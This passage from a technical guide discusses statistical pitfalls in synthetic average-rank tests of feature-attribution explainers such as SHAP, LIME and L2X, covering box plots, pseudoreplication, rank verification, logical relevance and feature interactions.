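The usual box plot shows how an explainer's average ranks vary between inputs to one fitted model. It doesn't indicate how much the result would change with new data, a newly trained model or another run of the explainer, so the tester has to measure that separately.

### Reading a box plot that starts at the ideal

The box runs from the first quartile of the scores to the third, with a line at the median. By default, Matplotlib, a plotting library for Python, extends each whisker to the farthest score within 1.5 box lengths of the box and draws each score beyond that as a separate point, called an outlier. These whiskers cover about 99.3% of a normal distribution (Krzywinski and Altman, 2014, *Visualizing samples with box plots*). Average ranks are far from normally distributed, because no score can be below the ideal and a good explainer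 has many scores exactly equal to it.

| Part of the plot that touches the ideal line | Instances with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| End of the lower whisker | at least one |
| Bottom of the box | about a quarter or more |
| Median | about half or more |
| Top of the box | about three quarters or more |

If the top of the box touches the line, the box is flat. The whiskers then have no length, since they extend at most 1.5 times the height of the box, and every imperfect instance becomes an outlier. With the usual way of interpolating quartiles, this happens once 376 of 500 instances have a perfect score. The other 124 could all have the worst possible score, which for Function 1 would raise the mean from 1.5 to 6.0. If the tester hides the outliers, for example with Matplotlib's `showfliers=False`, the plot looks the same as a perfect explainer's.

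Drawing the outliers only partly solves the problem. With two relevant features, every average rank is a multiple of 0.5, so many failures can share a score and appear as a single dot. Here are three invented explainers for Function 1, each with 500 instances:

| | Scores | Box | Perfect instances | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 at 1.5, 100 at 2 | flat at 1.5 | 80% | 1.6 | 2 |
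| B | 400 at 1.5, 100 at 10.5 | flat at 1.5 | 80% | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| C | 500 at 2 | flat at 2 | 0% | 2.0 | 2 |

A and B have identical boxes, each with one dot above it. C looks worst of the three, although B is no better than chance on a fifth of its instances.

Testers should therefore report the share of perfect instances, the mean and an upper percentile beside the plot. The share shows how often the explainer fails, and the mean and percentile show how badly. In Matplotlib, `whis=(0, 95)` ends the upper whisker at the 95th percentile even if the box is flat, and `showmeans=True` adds the mean. The caption should give the number of instances and the whisker rule. Krzywinski and Altman found both in fewer than 20% of the box-plot figures *Nature Methods* published in 2013.

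Some box plots have notches that mark an approximate 95% confidence interval for the median. The interval extends $1.58\times\text{IQR}/\sqrt n$ to each side of the median, where IQR is the length of the box and $n$ is the number of scores. If the box is flat, the interval has zero width, which wrongly suggests that the median is known exactly. The formula also assumes that the scores are independent.

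### Why 500 instances are not 500 trials

All the instances in a typical test share one data set and one model, and often one background sample. If the model has learned a chance pattern in $X_7$, that feature may outrank a weak relevant feature at many instances. Another data set would probably produce a different chance pattern, or a weaker one.

Treating such measurements as independent is a mistake that biologists call pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example in which two rats are each measured ten times, and the true population mean is 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which misses the true mean. Using only each rat's average gives an interval of −46.3 to 119.4. More measurements of the same two rats would narrow the first interval without adding information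 about other rats. In an average-rank test, each data set with its fitted model corresponds to a rat, and its instances correspond to the measurements of that rat.

The intraclass correlation expresses how similar the scores within a data set are. Write the score of instance $i$ in data set $g$ as $\mu+u_g+e_{gi}$, where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $u_g$ is a shift shared by the whole data set and $e_{gi}$ is the rest. With variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ for the last two terms, the intraclass correlation is

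$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

It is 0 if all data sets have the same expected score, and 1 if all instances in a data set have the same score. It is also the correlation between the scores of two instances from the same data set. The variance of the mean of $m$ such scores is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing $m$ by it gives the effective number of instances. With $m=500$ and $\rho=0.05$, the design effect is 25.95, so the 500 instances estimate the overall mean only about as precisely as 19 instances, each from a separate data set and model.

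| Instances from one data set | $\rho=0.01$ | $\rho=0.05$ | $\rho=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 500 | 83 | 19 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 20 | 5.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, so explaining 10,000 instances instead of 500 barely increases it when $\rho=0.05$. For the mean, 100 instances per data set are often enough. The 95th percentile needs more, because with 100 instances it depends on the five or six highest scores. Between 200 and 500 instances is a reasonable compromise.

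A tester with only one data set can't estimate $\rho$. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, repeated a related test with four random seeds, each with its own data set, neural network and attributions. The score was the rank correlation between the true and estimated attributions, averaged over roughly 840 to 920 correctly classified test instances. On a linear task, the standard deviation of this average between seeds ranged from 0.027 to 0.061, depending on the explainer. A correlation lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 1. If the instances were independent, the standard deviation of the average would therefore not be expected to exceed 0.033, but it did for four of the five explainers. If the scores within each seed had a standard deviation of 0.2, SHAP's standard deviation of 0.047 between seeds would correspond to a $\rho$ of about 0.05.

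On Katakam's two nonlinear tasks, the standard deviations were only 0.003 to 0.010, which differences between instances alone could explain. They were probably this small because the formulas of the nonlinear functions stayed the same across seeds, whereas each seed drew new weights for the linear function. The tester therefore has to estimate $\rho$ from a pilot run of the test itself, and should decide whether a repeat includes a new function or only new data.

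### Repeating the data, the training and the explainer

Repeats reduce uncertainty about the mean score, provided that they change the right things, but they do not remove the spread of scores across inputs, which is a property of the explainer on a particular model.

Mohammadi and colleagues use box plots to show variation over both instances and repeats. For local explainers, each box contains the scores of instances from one data set, so a short box means that the explainer does about equally well on different inputs. For global feature selectors, each box contains one score per newly generated data set (100 data sets according to the main text, 30 according to the appendix), so a short box means that the result hardly depends on the data drawn.

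A nested design separates the sources of variation:

| Level | What changes | What stays the same | Example number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set | all rows, including the instances to explain | the function | $G=20$ |
| Model | the random seed for training | the data set | $T=2$ per data set |
| Explainer run | the coalitions or altered copies, and the background sample | the model and the instances | $E=2$ per model |
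| Instance | the input | the model and the run | $m=200$ per data set |

Let $\sigma_D^2$, $\sigma_M^2$, $\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma_I^2$ be the variances due to data sets, models, explainer runs and instances. If all models and runs for a data set explain the same instances, the variance of the overall mean is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{G}+\frac{\sigma_M^2}{GT}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{GTE}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{Gm}.$$

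Suppose the standard deviations are 0.4 for data sets, 0.2 for models, 0.1 for explainer runs and 2 for instances, which gives $\rho=0.05$ for a test with one model and one run per data set. The design in the table requires 16,000 explanations and has a standard error of 0.10. Using all 16,000 explanations on instances of a single model gives a standard error of 0.46. A tester who treated those instances as independent would report a standard error of 0.016, about 29 times too small.

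Every term in the formula has $G$ in the denominator, so adding data sets reduces all of them. Using 80 data sets, with one model and one run for each, gives a standard error of 0.05 from 16,000 explanations, but requires training 80 models instead of 40. Repeated models and runs are needed only to find the sources of variation, and a small pilot is enough for that. For instance, half the average squared difference between the mean scores of two runs on the same model estimates $\sigma_E^2$. An explainer that computes exact Shapley values without sampling needs only one run per model.

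### Comparing two explainers

The tester should compare explainers on the same models and instances. An instance where a relevant feature has almost no effect is difficult for any explainer, and subtracting one explainer's score from another's removes much of this shared difficulty. The tester then averages the differences within each data set and tests whether the mean of these averages is zero.

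Suppose five data sets with 500 instances each give average differences of −0.6, −0.1, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.3 between explainers A and B. Their mean is −0.24, in favour of A, and their standard deviation is 0.305. A paired $t$ test has

$$t=\frac{-0.24}{0.305/\sqrt5}=-1.76$$

with four degrees of freedom, so $p$ is about 0.15 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.62 to 0.14. If the tester instead used all 2,500 differences as independent values with a standard deviation of 2, $t$ would be −6 and A's advantage would appear certain.

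Pairing does not justify that shortcut, because the difference between the explainers can vary from one data set to another. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power*, simulated experiments in which each cluster of measurements contains both conditions, just as each data set here contains both explainers. When the effect varied between clusters and the analysis did not account for this, the false-positive rate rose above the intended 5%, reaching about 20% to 50% in the worst cases.

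Aarts and colleagues prefer a multilevel model to a paired test on cluster averages. The multilevel model estimates the variation within and between clusters together. They argue that averaging loses information and can bias the estimate when clusters differ in size. With synthetic data, one can explain the same number of instances in every data set, so the simpler paired test is usually adequate.

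The Wilcoxon signed-rank test doesn't assume normally distributed differences, but five data sets are too few for it. Even if all five favour the same explainer, the two-sided $p$-value is 0.0625, so at least six are needed to get below 0.05. Katakam leaves significance tests to future work and suggests the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, but that test ignores the pairing between the two explainers' results. On the linear task, the new method's average correlation was 0.707 and LIME's was 0.696, a gap smaller than either method's standard deviation across seeds. The gap could still be consistent if both scores rose and fell together, but checking this requires the four paired differences.

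The test should be run separately for each function. Functions 1 to 4 are not a random sample of functions, so treating them as four repeats would not support a conclusion about functions in general.

### Deciding whether two ranks really differ

Sampling error also affects the ranking for a single instance. To measure how often a ranking is reliable, Goldwasser and Hooker ran two Shapley estimators, one of them Kernel SHAP, 50 times on each of 30 inputs from each of five real data sets. For more than a quarter of the inputs from German Credit, which has 20 features, they could not verify even the top-ranked feature at the 5% level. The median number of ranks they could verify on this data set was one at the 5% level and two at the 20% level.

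To check the top-$k$ set, let $s_i$ be the standard error of the absolute attribution $|a_i|$, and $c_{ij}$ the covariance between the errors of features $i$ and $j$. The standardised difference is

$$D_{ij}=\frac{|a_i|-|a_j|}{\sqrt{s_i^2+s_j^2-2c_{ij}}}.$$

*Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) proves that only the smallest $D_{ij}$ needs to be checked, where $i$ is in the top $k$ and $j$ is not. If that value is at least 1.96, the top-$k$ set is verified at the 5% level without correcting for the number of pairs.

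The two features with the smallest standardised difference may not be the two closest to the boundary. Suppose the second-ranked feature has an attribution of 0.12, the third 0.05 and the fourth 0.03, with independent errors and standard errors of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. The second feature differs from the third by 2.47 standard errors but from the fourth by only 1.42, so the top-two set is not verified. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (2025), which provides the test that Goldwasser and Hooker use, shows that comparing only the winner with the runner-up is invalid when the variances are unequal.

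Sood's result also covers correlated estimates, whereas Goldwasser and Hooker assume independent ones. This distinction probably matters little for Kernel SHAP. Its attributions must add up to a fixed total, so their errors add up to zero. With 20 features and equal variances, the average correlation between two errors is therefore $-1/19$, and ignoring it makes the standard error of a difference about 3% too small on average. The absolute value of an estimate near zero is a greater concern, because it is neither normal nor unbiased, and the estimates for irrelevant features are usually near zero.

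The test helps to explain imperfect scores. If an irrelevant feature is in the top $k$ and the set is verified, more samples are unlikely to remove it, so the cause is probably the model, the value function or another setting. If the set is not verified, a larger sampling budget may change the score. Goldwasser and Hooker's formula for the number of samples needed to separate two features is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{|a_i|-|a_j|}\right)^2(\tau_i^2+\tau_j^2),$$

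where $\tau_i^2$ and $\tau_j^2$ are the variances of a single sample. Halving the gap between the attributions quadruples the number of samples. The tester should not simply keep adding samples until the test succeeds, because repeated testing increases the chance of verifying a wrong set. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid this either with a sequential test designed for repeated checks or by discarding the samples after a failure and drawing new ones.

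These tests treat the fitted model as fixed. Mohammadi and colleagues account for uncertainty in the model by using a Gaussian process, which gives a distribution of possible functions and therefore a distribution for each attribution. From 1,000 draws, they estimate the probability that one feature has a larger absolute attribution than another. For one building in their energy data, two features had similar average attributions, but one attribution was much less certain than the other. These probabilities are reliable only if the Gaussian process describes the data well, and they don't replace a comparison across data sets.

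### Putting functions on one scale

Raw average ranks from functions with different $d$ or $k$ should not be pooled. Suppose two explainers are tested on two functions, both with two relevant features, one with 10 features in total and the other with 100:

| | 10 features | 100 features | Mean of the raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 1.5 | 20 | 10.75 |
| Explainer B | 5.5 | 15 | 10.25 |

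B has the better mean, although it is no better than chance on the smaller function, where A is perfect. The function with 100 features dominates the mean because its scores can range from 1.5 to 99.5, while scores on the smaller function cannot exceed 9.5.

Subtracting the ideal and dividing by the width of the range puts both on the same scale:

$$q=\frac{\bar r-(k+1)/2}{d-k}.$$

This normalised score equals one minus the AUROC, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A scores 0 and 0.19 on the two functions (mean 0.09), and B scores 0.50 and 0.14 (mean 0.32), so A is now clearly ahead.

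The correction also matters when $d$ is the same. The ideal average rank is 2.5 for Function 3 but 1.5 for Function 1. If a switch function's branches have different numbers of relevant features, the tester should normalise each instance with its own $k$ before averaging. Scores from several functions are better averaged within each function first, so that a function with more instances doesn't count for more.

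Normalised scores can hide how many irrelevant features a user would have to read past. With two relevant features, a score of 0.05 means that an average of 0.9 irrelevant features rank ahead of each relevant one when $d=20$, but 50 do when $d=1{,}002$. The results for each function should therefore also include the raw average rank, $d$ and $k$.

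## When a correct attribution gives a relevant feature a low rank

Even a relevant feature with a large overall effect may contribute almost nothing to a particular prediction. A correct explainer then gives it a tiny attribution, and an irrelevant feature with a small spurious attribution can outrank it. A better explainer can't remove this effect on the score, but the tester can calculate its size if the function is known.

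### Function 1, instance by instance

Function 1 is $X_1^2-0.5X_2^2+\sin(2\pi X_1)$. No term contains both features, so with independent standard normal inputs the exact Shapley value of each feature is the value of its own terms minus their average:

$$\phi_1=x_1^2-1+\sin(2\pi x_1),\qquad \phi_2=-\tfrac12(x_2^2-1).$$

At $x_2=1$ and $x_2=-1$, $\phi_2$ is zero. The term $-0.5X_2^2$ then equals its average, so knowing $x_2$ doesn't move the expected output. Suppose the largest spurious attribution at each instance is 0.1. $X_2$ falls behind that irrelevant feature whenever $|x_2^2-1|<0.2$, which means that $|x_2|$ lies between 0.894 and 1.095. The probability is

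$$2\,[\Phi(1.095)-\Phi(0.894)]\approx0.098,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. So a correct explainer ranks $X_2$ too low in about 10% of instances.

The same thing happens to $X_1$, although it accounts for most of the function's variance. Its attribution $\phi_1$ is zero at six values of $x_1$ and stays within 0.1 of zero for all $x_1$ between about 0.17 and 0.36. The table shows how often each feature ranks below an irrelevant one, for three sizes of the largest spurious attribution.

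| Largest spurious attribution | $X_2$ falls behind | $X_1$ falls behind | Average rank misses the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 16% | 33% |

In the last row, more than a quarter of the instances do not reach the ideal score, so the top of the box would be above the dotted line even though the attributions of both relevant features are exact.

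An explainer based on slopes gives $X_2$ a low rank at different instances. The slope of Function 1 in $X_2$ is $-x_2$, so if the largest spurious slope is 0.1, $X_2$ ranks below a spurious feature when $|x_2|<0.1$, in about 8% of instances. At $x_2=0$ the slope is zero while the Shapley value is 0.5, and at $x_2=1$ the slope is −1 while the Shapley value is zero. Both explainers are correct, but they measure different quantities. At $x_2=0$ the term is at its maximum, so it contributes more than its average, but a small change in $x_2$ hardly affects it.

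Multiplying the slope by the feature's value, which gives the Shapley values of a linear model, doesn't help here. The product is $-x_2^2$, which is smaller than 0.1 in absolute value in 25% of instances.

Balancing the function doesn't solve the problem either. With independent features, a feature's exact Shapley values average to zero over the data. If they vary continuously, they must pass through zero somewhere, and some instances will be close to that point. Such instances are even more common for features that act through products. A relevant feature avoids this if it enters the function linearly and takes only the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, because its contribution always has the same size. But a test built entirely from such features couldn't assess how well methods handle curved effects.

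### A reference that a perfect explainer would reach

Mohammadi and colleagues draw the ideal average rank as a dotted line and describe it as "perfect identification of influential features". On a fitted model, even an explainer without any error will usually have an average rank that differs from this ideal at some instances, so a gap between a box and the line isn't necessarily the explainer's error.

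Suppose the fitted model is Function 1 plus $0.05X_j$ for each of the 18 irrelevant features. This is a good model, since the added terms make up only 1.5% of the variance of its predictions. Its exact Shapley value for an irrelevant feature is $0.05x_j$, and the largest of the 18 is typically about 0.1 in absolute value. The expected average rank is

$$1.5+\tfrac{18}{2}\,(p_1+p_2),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that a given irrelevant feature outranks $X_1$ and $X_2$. Here they are about 0.044 and 0.039, so exact Shapley values have an expected score of about 2.2. Exact slopes on the same model score about 1.9. The difference of 0.3 comes entirely from their definitions of importance.

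Individual scores can be much worse. At $x_2=1.01$, the average rank is about 9 even if $X_1$ ranks first. A reader would probably mistake this outlier for a failure of the explainer.

A more realistic reference is the distribution of scores from exact attributions of the true function, combined with spurious attributions of the size found in the fitted model:

1. For each explained instance, compute the exact attributions of the relevant features from the formula. Use Shapley values as the reference for SHAP-style explainers and slopes for explainers that report slopes.
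2. For the irrelevant features, use the fitted model's attributions at the same instance, taken from a run with a large sampling budget.
3. Rank all the features and plot the resulting average ranks as an extra box beside the explainers.

The distance between this box and the dotted line shows how much of the score comes from weak local effects and an imperfect model. An explainer whose box is clearly higher than the reference has other errors, such as sampling error or a poor choice of settings. The tester can repeat step 2 with the spurious attributions from the explainer's ordinary run to see how much its sampling noise adds to the score.

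An explainer could score below this reference by setting small attributions of irrelevant features to zero, or by wrongly exaggerating the attribution of $X_2$ near $x_2=1$. The reference also requires a function with exact attributions, so it can't be used for Functions 2 and 4 with standard normal inputs.

When an explainer computes exact attributions of the fitted model, as Mohammadi and colleagues' new explainer does, its box is a better target for the other SHAP-style explainers than the dotted line. Any spread in that box comes from the function and the model.

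It's also useful to plot each instance's average rank against the smallest exact attribution of a relevant feature. Bad scores are expected where this value is near zero, but they need another explanation where every relevant feature has a large effect.

### Relevant features that change with the instance

Instead of changing the reference, one can change the list of relevant features. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that several earlier synthetic tests for tabular data define importance globally and then use it to judge local explanations. The formula of a switch function shows which features are in use at each instance, so it seems to meet this objection. However, exact Shapley values don't follow this division between the features in use and the rest.

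Take the function that equals $X_1$ if $X_3<0$ and $X_2$ otherwise, with three independent standard normal features. At an instance with $x_3<0$ the output is $x_1$, and changing $x_2$ has no effect. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac34x_1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac14x_2,\qquad \phi_3=\tfrac14(x_1-x_2).$$

The inactive feature $x_2$ gets credit because the Shapley formula also covers subsets in which $x_3$ is unknown. When only $x_2$ is known, the output has an even chance of being $x_2$, so the expected output is $x_2/2$. At the instance $x_1=0.5$, $x_2=2$, the attributions to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0.375, 0.5 and −0.375, so $x_2$ ranks first. In 45% of instances with $x_3<0$, $x_2$ outranks at least one of the other two features, and exact Shapley values will miss the ideal score in those instances, even on the true function, if the tester scores each instance against the features in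 use.

A slope-based explainer correctly gives $X_2$ zero at this instance, but it also gives $X_3$ zero because a small change in $x_3$ has no effect unless it crosses the switching point.

#### Explainers that encode the answer

Some explainers can learn to leave out the switching feature. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied L2X and a similar method, INVASE. Both jointly train a selector network, which receives the whole input and selects a few features, and a predictor network, which predicts the response from those features alone. If the predictions are accurate, the selected features appear to contain the important information.

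The choice of features can itself carry information. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, the selector can classify the digit from the full image and then choose one particular pixel for a 3 and another for an 8. The predictor only has to learn which pixel stands for which digit, and the pixel's brightness doesn't matter. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features selects at most one feature per instance.

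In one experiment on images of digits, L2X selected a single pixel from each image, and its predictor was right 96.0% of the time. The same selections were then given to a separate network, which had been trained on random subsets of pixels and so could not have learned to infer the digit from which pixel L2X chose. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

The selector can signal a branch of a switch function in the same way. If it selects $X_1$ and $X_2$ on one branch and $X_3$ to $X_6$ on the other, the predictor can infer which branch applies without the switching feature. Jethani and colleagues tested this on three data sets with 11 features, where the sign of $X_{11}$ determines which of two formulas applies. Their method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random subsets to prevent this signaling.

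| Explainer | Selected the switching feature | Share of all relevant features selected | Accuracy of its own predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24%, 31%, 62% | 79%, 81%, 81% | 67%, 71%, 77% |
| INVASE | 41%, 47%, 38% | 81%, 80%, 86% | 71%, 71%, 81% |
| REAL-X | 100%, 100%, 100% | 98%, 97%, 94% | 70%, 72%, 80% |

INVASE often omitted the switching feature, yet its accuracy was about the same as REAL-X's. The predictor's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selection is right. However, on the first data set, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

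An average-rank test has an advantage here, since it compares the ranking with a known list and gives no credit for a code. But it can detect that an explainer missed a switching feature only if that feature is on the list. For an instance of the first data set where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are in use, one explainer might rank $X_{11}$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ first, in that order, while another ranks $X_1$ and $X_2$ first and $X_{11}$ last. If $X_{11}$ counts as relevant, the first explainer scores an ideal 2 and the second 4.67. If it doesn't count, the first scores 2.5 and the second an ideal 1.5, which reverses the order of the two explainers.

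Chen and colleagues count the switching feature as relevant in their switch problem, where L2X beat the other explainers. But they scored the explainers by median rank, which stays ideal if an explainer misses only that feature, so the result doesn't show whether L2X found it.

The encoding problem affects explainers that are trained jointly with a predictor to select features. SHAP and LIME compute attributions from the outputs of an existing model, so they have no jointly trained predictor that could learn a code.

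### Logical relevance and exact SHAP scores

In the switch example, exact Shapley values ranked a feature first even though changing it could not affect the output on the active branch. In a series of papers, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues treat such cases as evidence that SHAP scores are unsound. Their argument is about exact values, so drawing more samples would not answer it.

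*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines relevance using logic. For a given model and instance, a set of features guarantees the prediction if the prediction stays the same as long as those features keep their values, whatever the others do. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise. For regression, the paper counts two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen threshold $\delta$.

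Since the average-rank test defines relevance differently, "logically relevant" and "logically irrelevant" will refer to this new sense.

One of their examples has only two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

At the instance $(1,1)$ the output is 1. Keeping $x_1=1$ guarantees this, whatever $x_2$ is, so $X_1$ is logically relevant and $X_2$ is logically irrelevant. The expected output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with $x_1$ known, 1.25 with $x_2$ known and 1 with both known. The Shapley values are therefore

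$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1.25)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1.25-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25.$$

The feature that settles the prediction gets zero, and the feature that can't change it gets all the credit.

Such cases aren't rare among small functions. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary variables. In 61.7% of them, at least one instance has a logically irrelevant feature with a larger absolute Shapley value than a logically relevant one. Across all the functions, this happens in about one in ten instances. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of binary variables.

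#### Replies and counter-replies

The problem can also occur outside Boolean functions. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) answered an early version of the objection that the examples are too special by moving from binary classifiers to features with more values and to more than two classes. Létoffé and colleagues add continuous regression functions with the same fault. These examples do not show how often the problem occurs in trained models.

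Another reply is that the sign of the Shapley value might separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. In the main example of Marques-Silva and Huang, the one logically irrelevant feature of a decision tree has a Shapley value of 0.17, and each of the three logically relevant features has a value of −0.12. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that the irrelevant feature has no role in keeping or changing the prediction, and that in other functions an irrelevant feature has the same sign as a relevant one. The reply also doesn't apply to an average-rank test, which ignores the sign.

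A more basic reply is that the two approaches measure different things. In the two-feature example, learning that $x_2=1$ raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25 when $x_1$ is unknown. The Shapley value averages over both orders of learning the features, so it includes this change. Logical relevance depends only on what is needed to guarantee the prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an earlier claim by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The theorem behind the claim covers features that never change the value function. $X_2$ does change it, so the example contradicts a common reading of the claim but not the theorem. A user who takes a SHAP score of zero to mean that a feature could change without affecting the prediction would still be badly misled.

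*A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* finds a similar mismatch in practice. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) used data on sites drilled for oil and gas, and measured how necessary each feature was by how often changing it changed the model's output. Features that SHAP or LIME ranked higher were not always more necessary.

In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) narrows this criticism to the usual value function and keeps the Shapley formula. Its replacement value function is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives $X_1$ a score of 1 and $X_2$ a score of 0.

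The replacement scores can be hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is logically relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no score that always respects logical relevance can be tractable in general. Létoffé and colleagues therefore estimate their scores, and for complex models they check the guarantee only on a sample of inputs.

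The replacement would also give odd results in an average-rank test. On the formula of Function 1, with $\delta=0$, only sets containing both $X_1$ and $X_2$ guarantee the output, so these two features get one half each and the average rank is always ideal, even at $x_2=1$. On the fitted model with the 18 small terms $0.05X_j$, only the full set of 20 features guarantees the output. Every feature then gets 1/20, and with averaged ties the score is 10.5, the chance value. Raising $\delta$ doesn't help with normal features, because an extreme enough $x_j$ changes the output by more than any threshold. With bounded features, a suitable threshold could restore the ideal score.

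#### Which cases can occur in the test

Marques-Silva and Huang list seven kinds of conflict between Shapley values and logical relevance. Six of them require a logically irrelevant feature to have a non-zero Shapley value. This can't happen on the true function in the standard average-rank test if the features are independent or the value function is marginal, because the features declared irrelevant are absent from the function and their Shapley values are exactly zero.

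| Conflict at one or more instances | Share of four-variable functions | Possible for a feature absent from the function? |
|---|---|---|
| A logically irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67% | No |
| It outranks a logically relevant feature | 61.72% | No |
| It outranks every other feature | 1.90% | No |
| A logically relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% | Does not depend on absent features |

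The remaining conflict, in which a logically relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero, does affect the test. It occurs in Function 1 at $x_2=1$, where changing $x_2$ would change the output. With normal inputs, an exact zero has probability zero, but values close to zero account for the 10% of instances calculated earlier. With binary inputs, exact zeros can be common. In the two-feature example, both features count as relevant because both appear in the function. If the tester added 18 unused features, then at the instance $(1,1)$, $X_2$ would rank first and $X_1$ would tie with the unused features for ranks 2 to 20. The relevant features' average rank would be 6 instead of 1.5, although the model and the attributions are both exact.

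The other conflicts return when the relevant features change with the instance, because the function still includes the features from the inactive branch. In the switch example, $X_2$ is logically irrelevant when $x_3<0$ but can still rank first. Testers who score SHAP-style explainers on a switch function should therefore compute the average rank of the exact Shapley values before interpreting the results.

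## How interactions between features change the result

When features act only in combination, one feature near its average can make all of their contributions small. These features therefore have near-zero contributions, and low ranks, at more instances than features that act alone. SHAP-style and LIME-style explainers also differ greatly in how they treat such features.

### Main effects and interactions

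With independent features, one can build the functional decomposition from the bottom up. The constant $f_\varnothing$ is the average output. The main effect of feature $i$ is what knowing $x_i$ adds to that average, and the interaction of features $i$ and $j$ is what knowing both adds beyond their main effects:

$$f_i(x_i)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_i=x_i]-f_\varnothing,$$

$$f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_i=x_i,X_j=x_j]-f_i(x_i)-f_j(x_j)-f_\varnothing.$$

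Larger groups follow the same pattern. A term's order is the number of features in it. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) calls these terms pure effects, because each excludes everything that a smaller group of its features explains.

The decomposition depends on the inputs as well as the formula. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ have mean zero, the product $X_1X_2$ is a pure interaction. If both have mean 1, the same product equals

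$$1+(X_1-1)+(X_2-1)+(X_1-1)(X_2-1),$$

and with variances of 1, the two main effects account for two thirds of its variance.

A ranking of attributions doesn't show whether a feature has a main effect, interactions, or both. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) gives the example $x_1+x_3+x_2x_3-2x_2x_3x_4$. Overall SHAP importance is equal for $x_1$ and $x_3$ and lower for $x_2$ and $x_4$. The decomposition shows that $x_1$ has only a main effect, $x_2$ and $x_4$ have only interactions, and $x_3$ has both.

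### Why Shapley values split an interaction equally

Suppose the features are revealed in random order, and a single term $f_T$ is worth $f_T(x_T)$ once all the features in $T$ have been revealed and zero before that. The last feature in $T$ to be revealed then gets the whole value. Each feature in $T$ is last in $1/|T|$ of the orderings, so its average share is $f_T(x_T)/|T|$. Adding up a feature's shares from all the terms that include it gives the Shapley formula used earlier for the functional decomposition. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) proves that this works for any decomposition of the function into a sum of terms, provided that the value of a subset of features is the sum of the terms that use only those features.

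Sivill and Flach argue against splitting an interaction's effect equally among its features, using the function $X_1+2X_2X_3$, where the features are independent with mean zero. At the instance $(1,1,1)$, equal splitting gives all three features an attribution of 1, although changing $X_2$ or $X_3$ would affect the output twice as much as changing $X_1$. Their alternative gives $X_2$ and $X_3$ one joint attribution of 2. To include this method in an average-rank test, the tester would have to convert group attributions into feature ranks, for instance by giving each feature its group's attribution and averaging the tied ranks.

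Another option is to report the interactions separately. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced SHAP interaction values, which divide each pair's interaction equally between its two features and define the main effect as the rest of the SHAP value. The remainder equals the main effect defined above only if the model has no interactions beyond pairs. For the product $X_1X_2X_3$ with means of zero, each feature's SHAP value is one third of the product, and its shares of its two pairwise interactions add up to one half of the product. The method therefore reports a main effect of minus one sixth of the product, although the true main effect is zero.

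### A product of two features under SHAP

Let $f=X_1X_2$, with independent standard normal features. Knowing one feature leaves the expected output at zero, so there are no main effects and

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12x_1x_2.$$

Both attributions have the same size at every instance, so an irrelevant feature that outranks one also outranks the other. If the largest spurious attribution is 0.1, this happens when $|x_1x_2|<0.2$. The probability is

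$$\frac2\pi\int_0^{0.2}K_0(z)\,dz\approx0.35,$$

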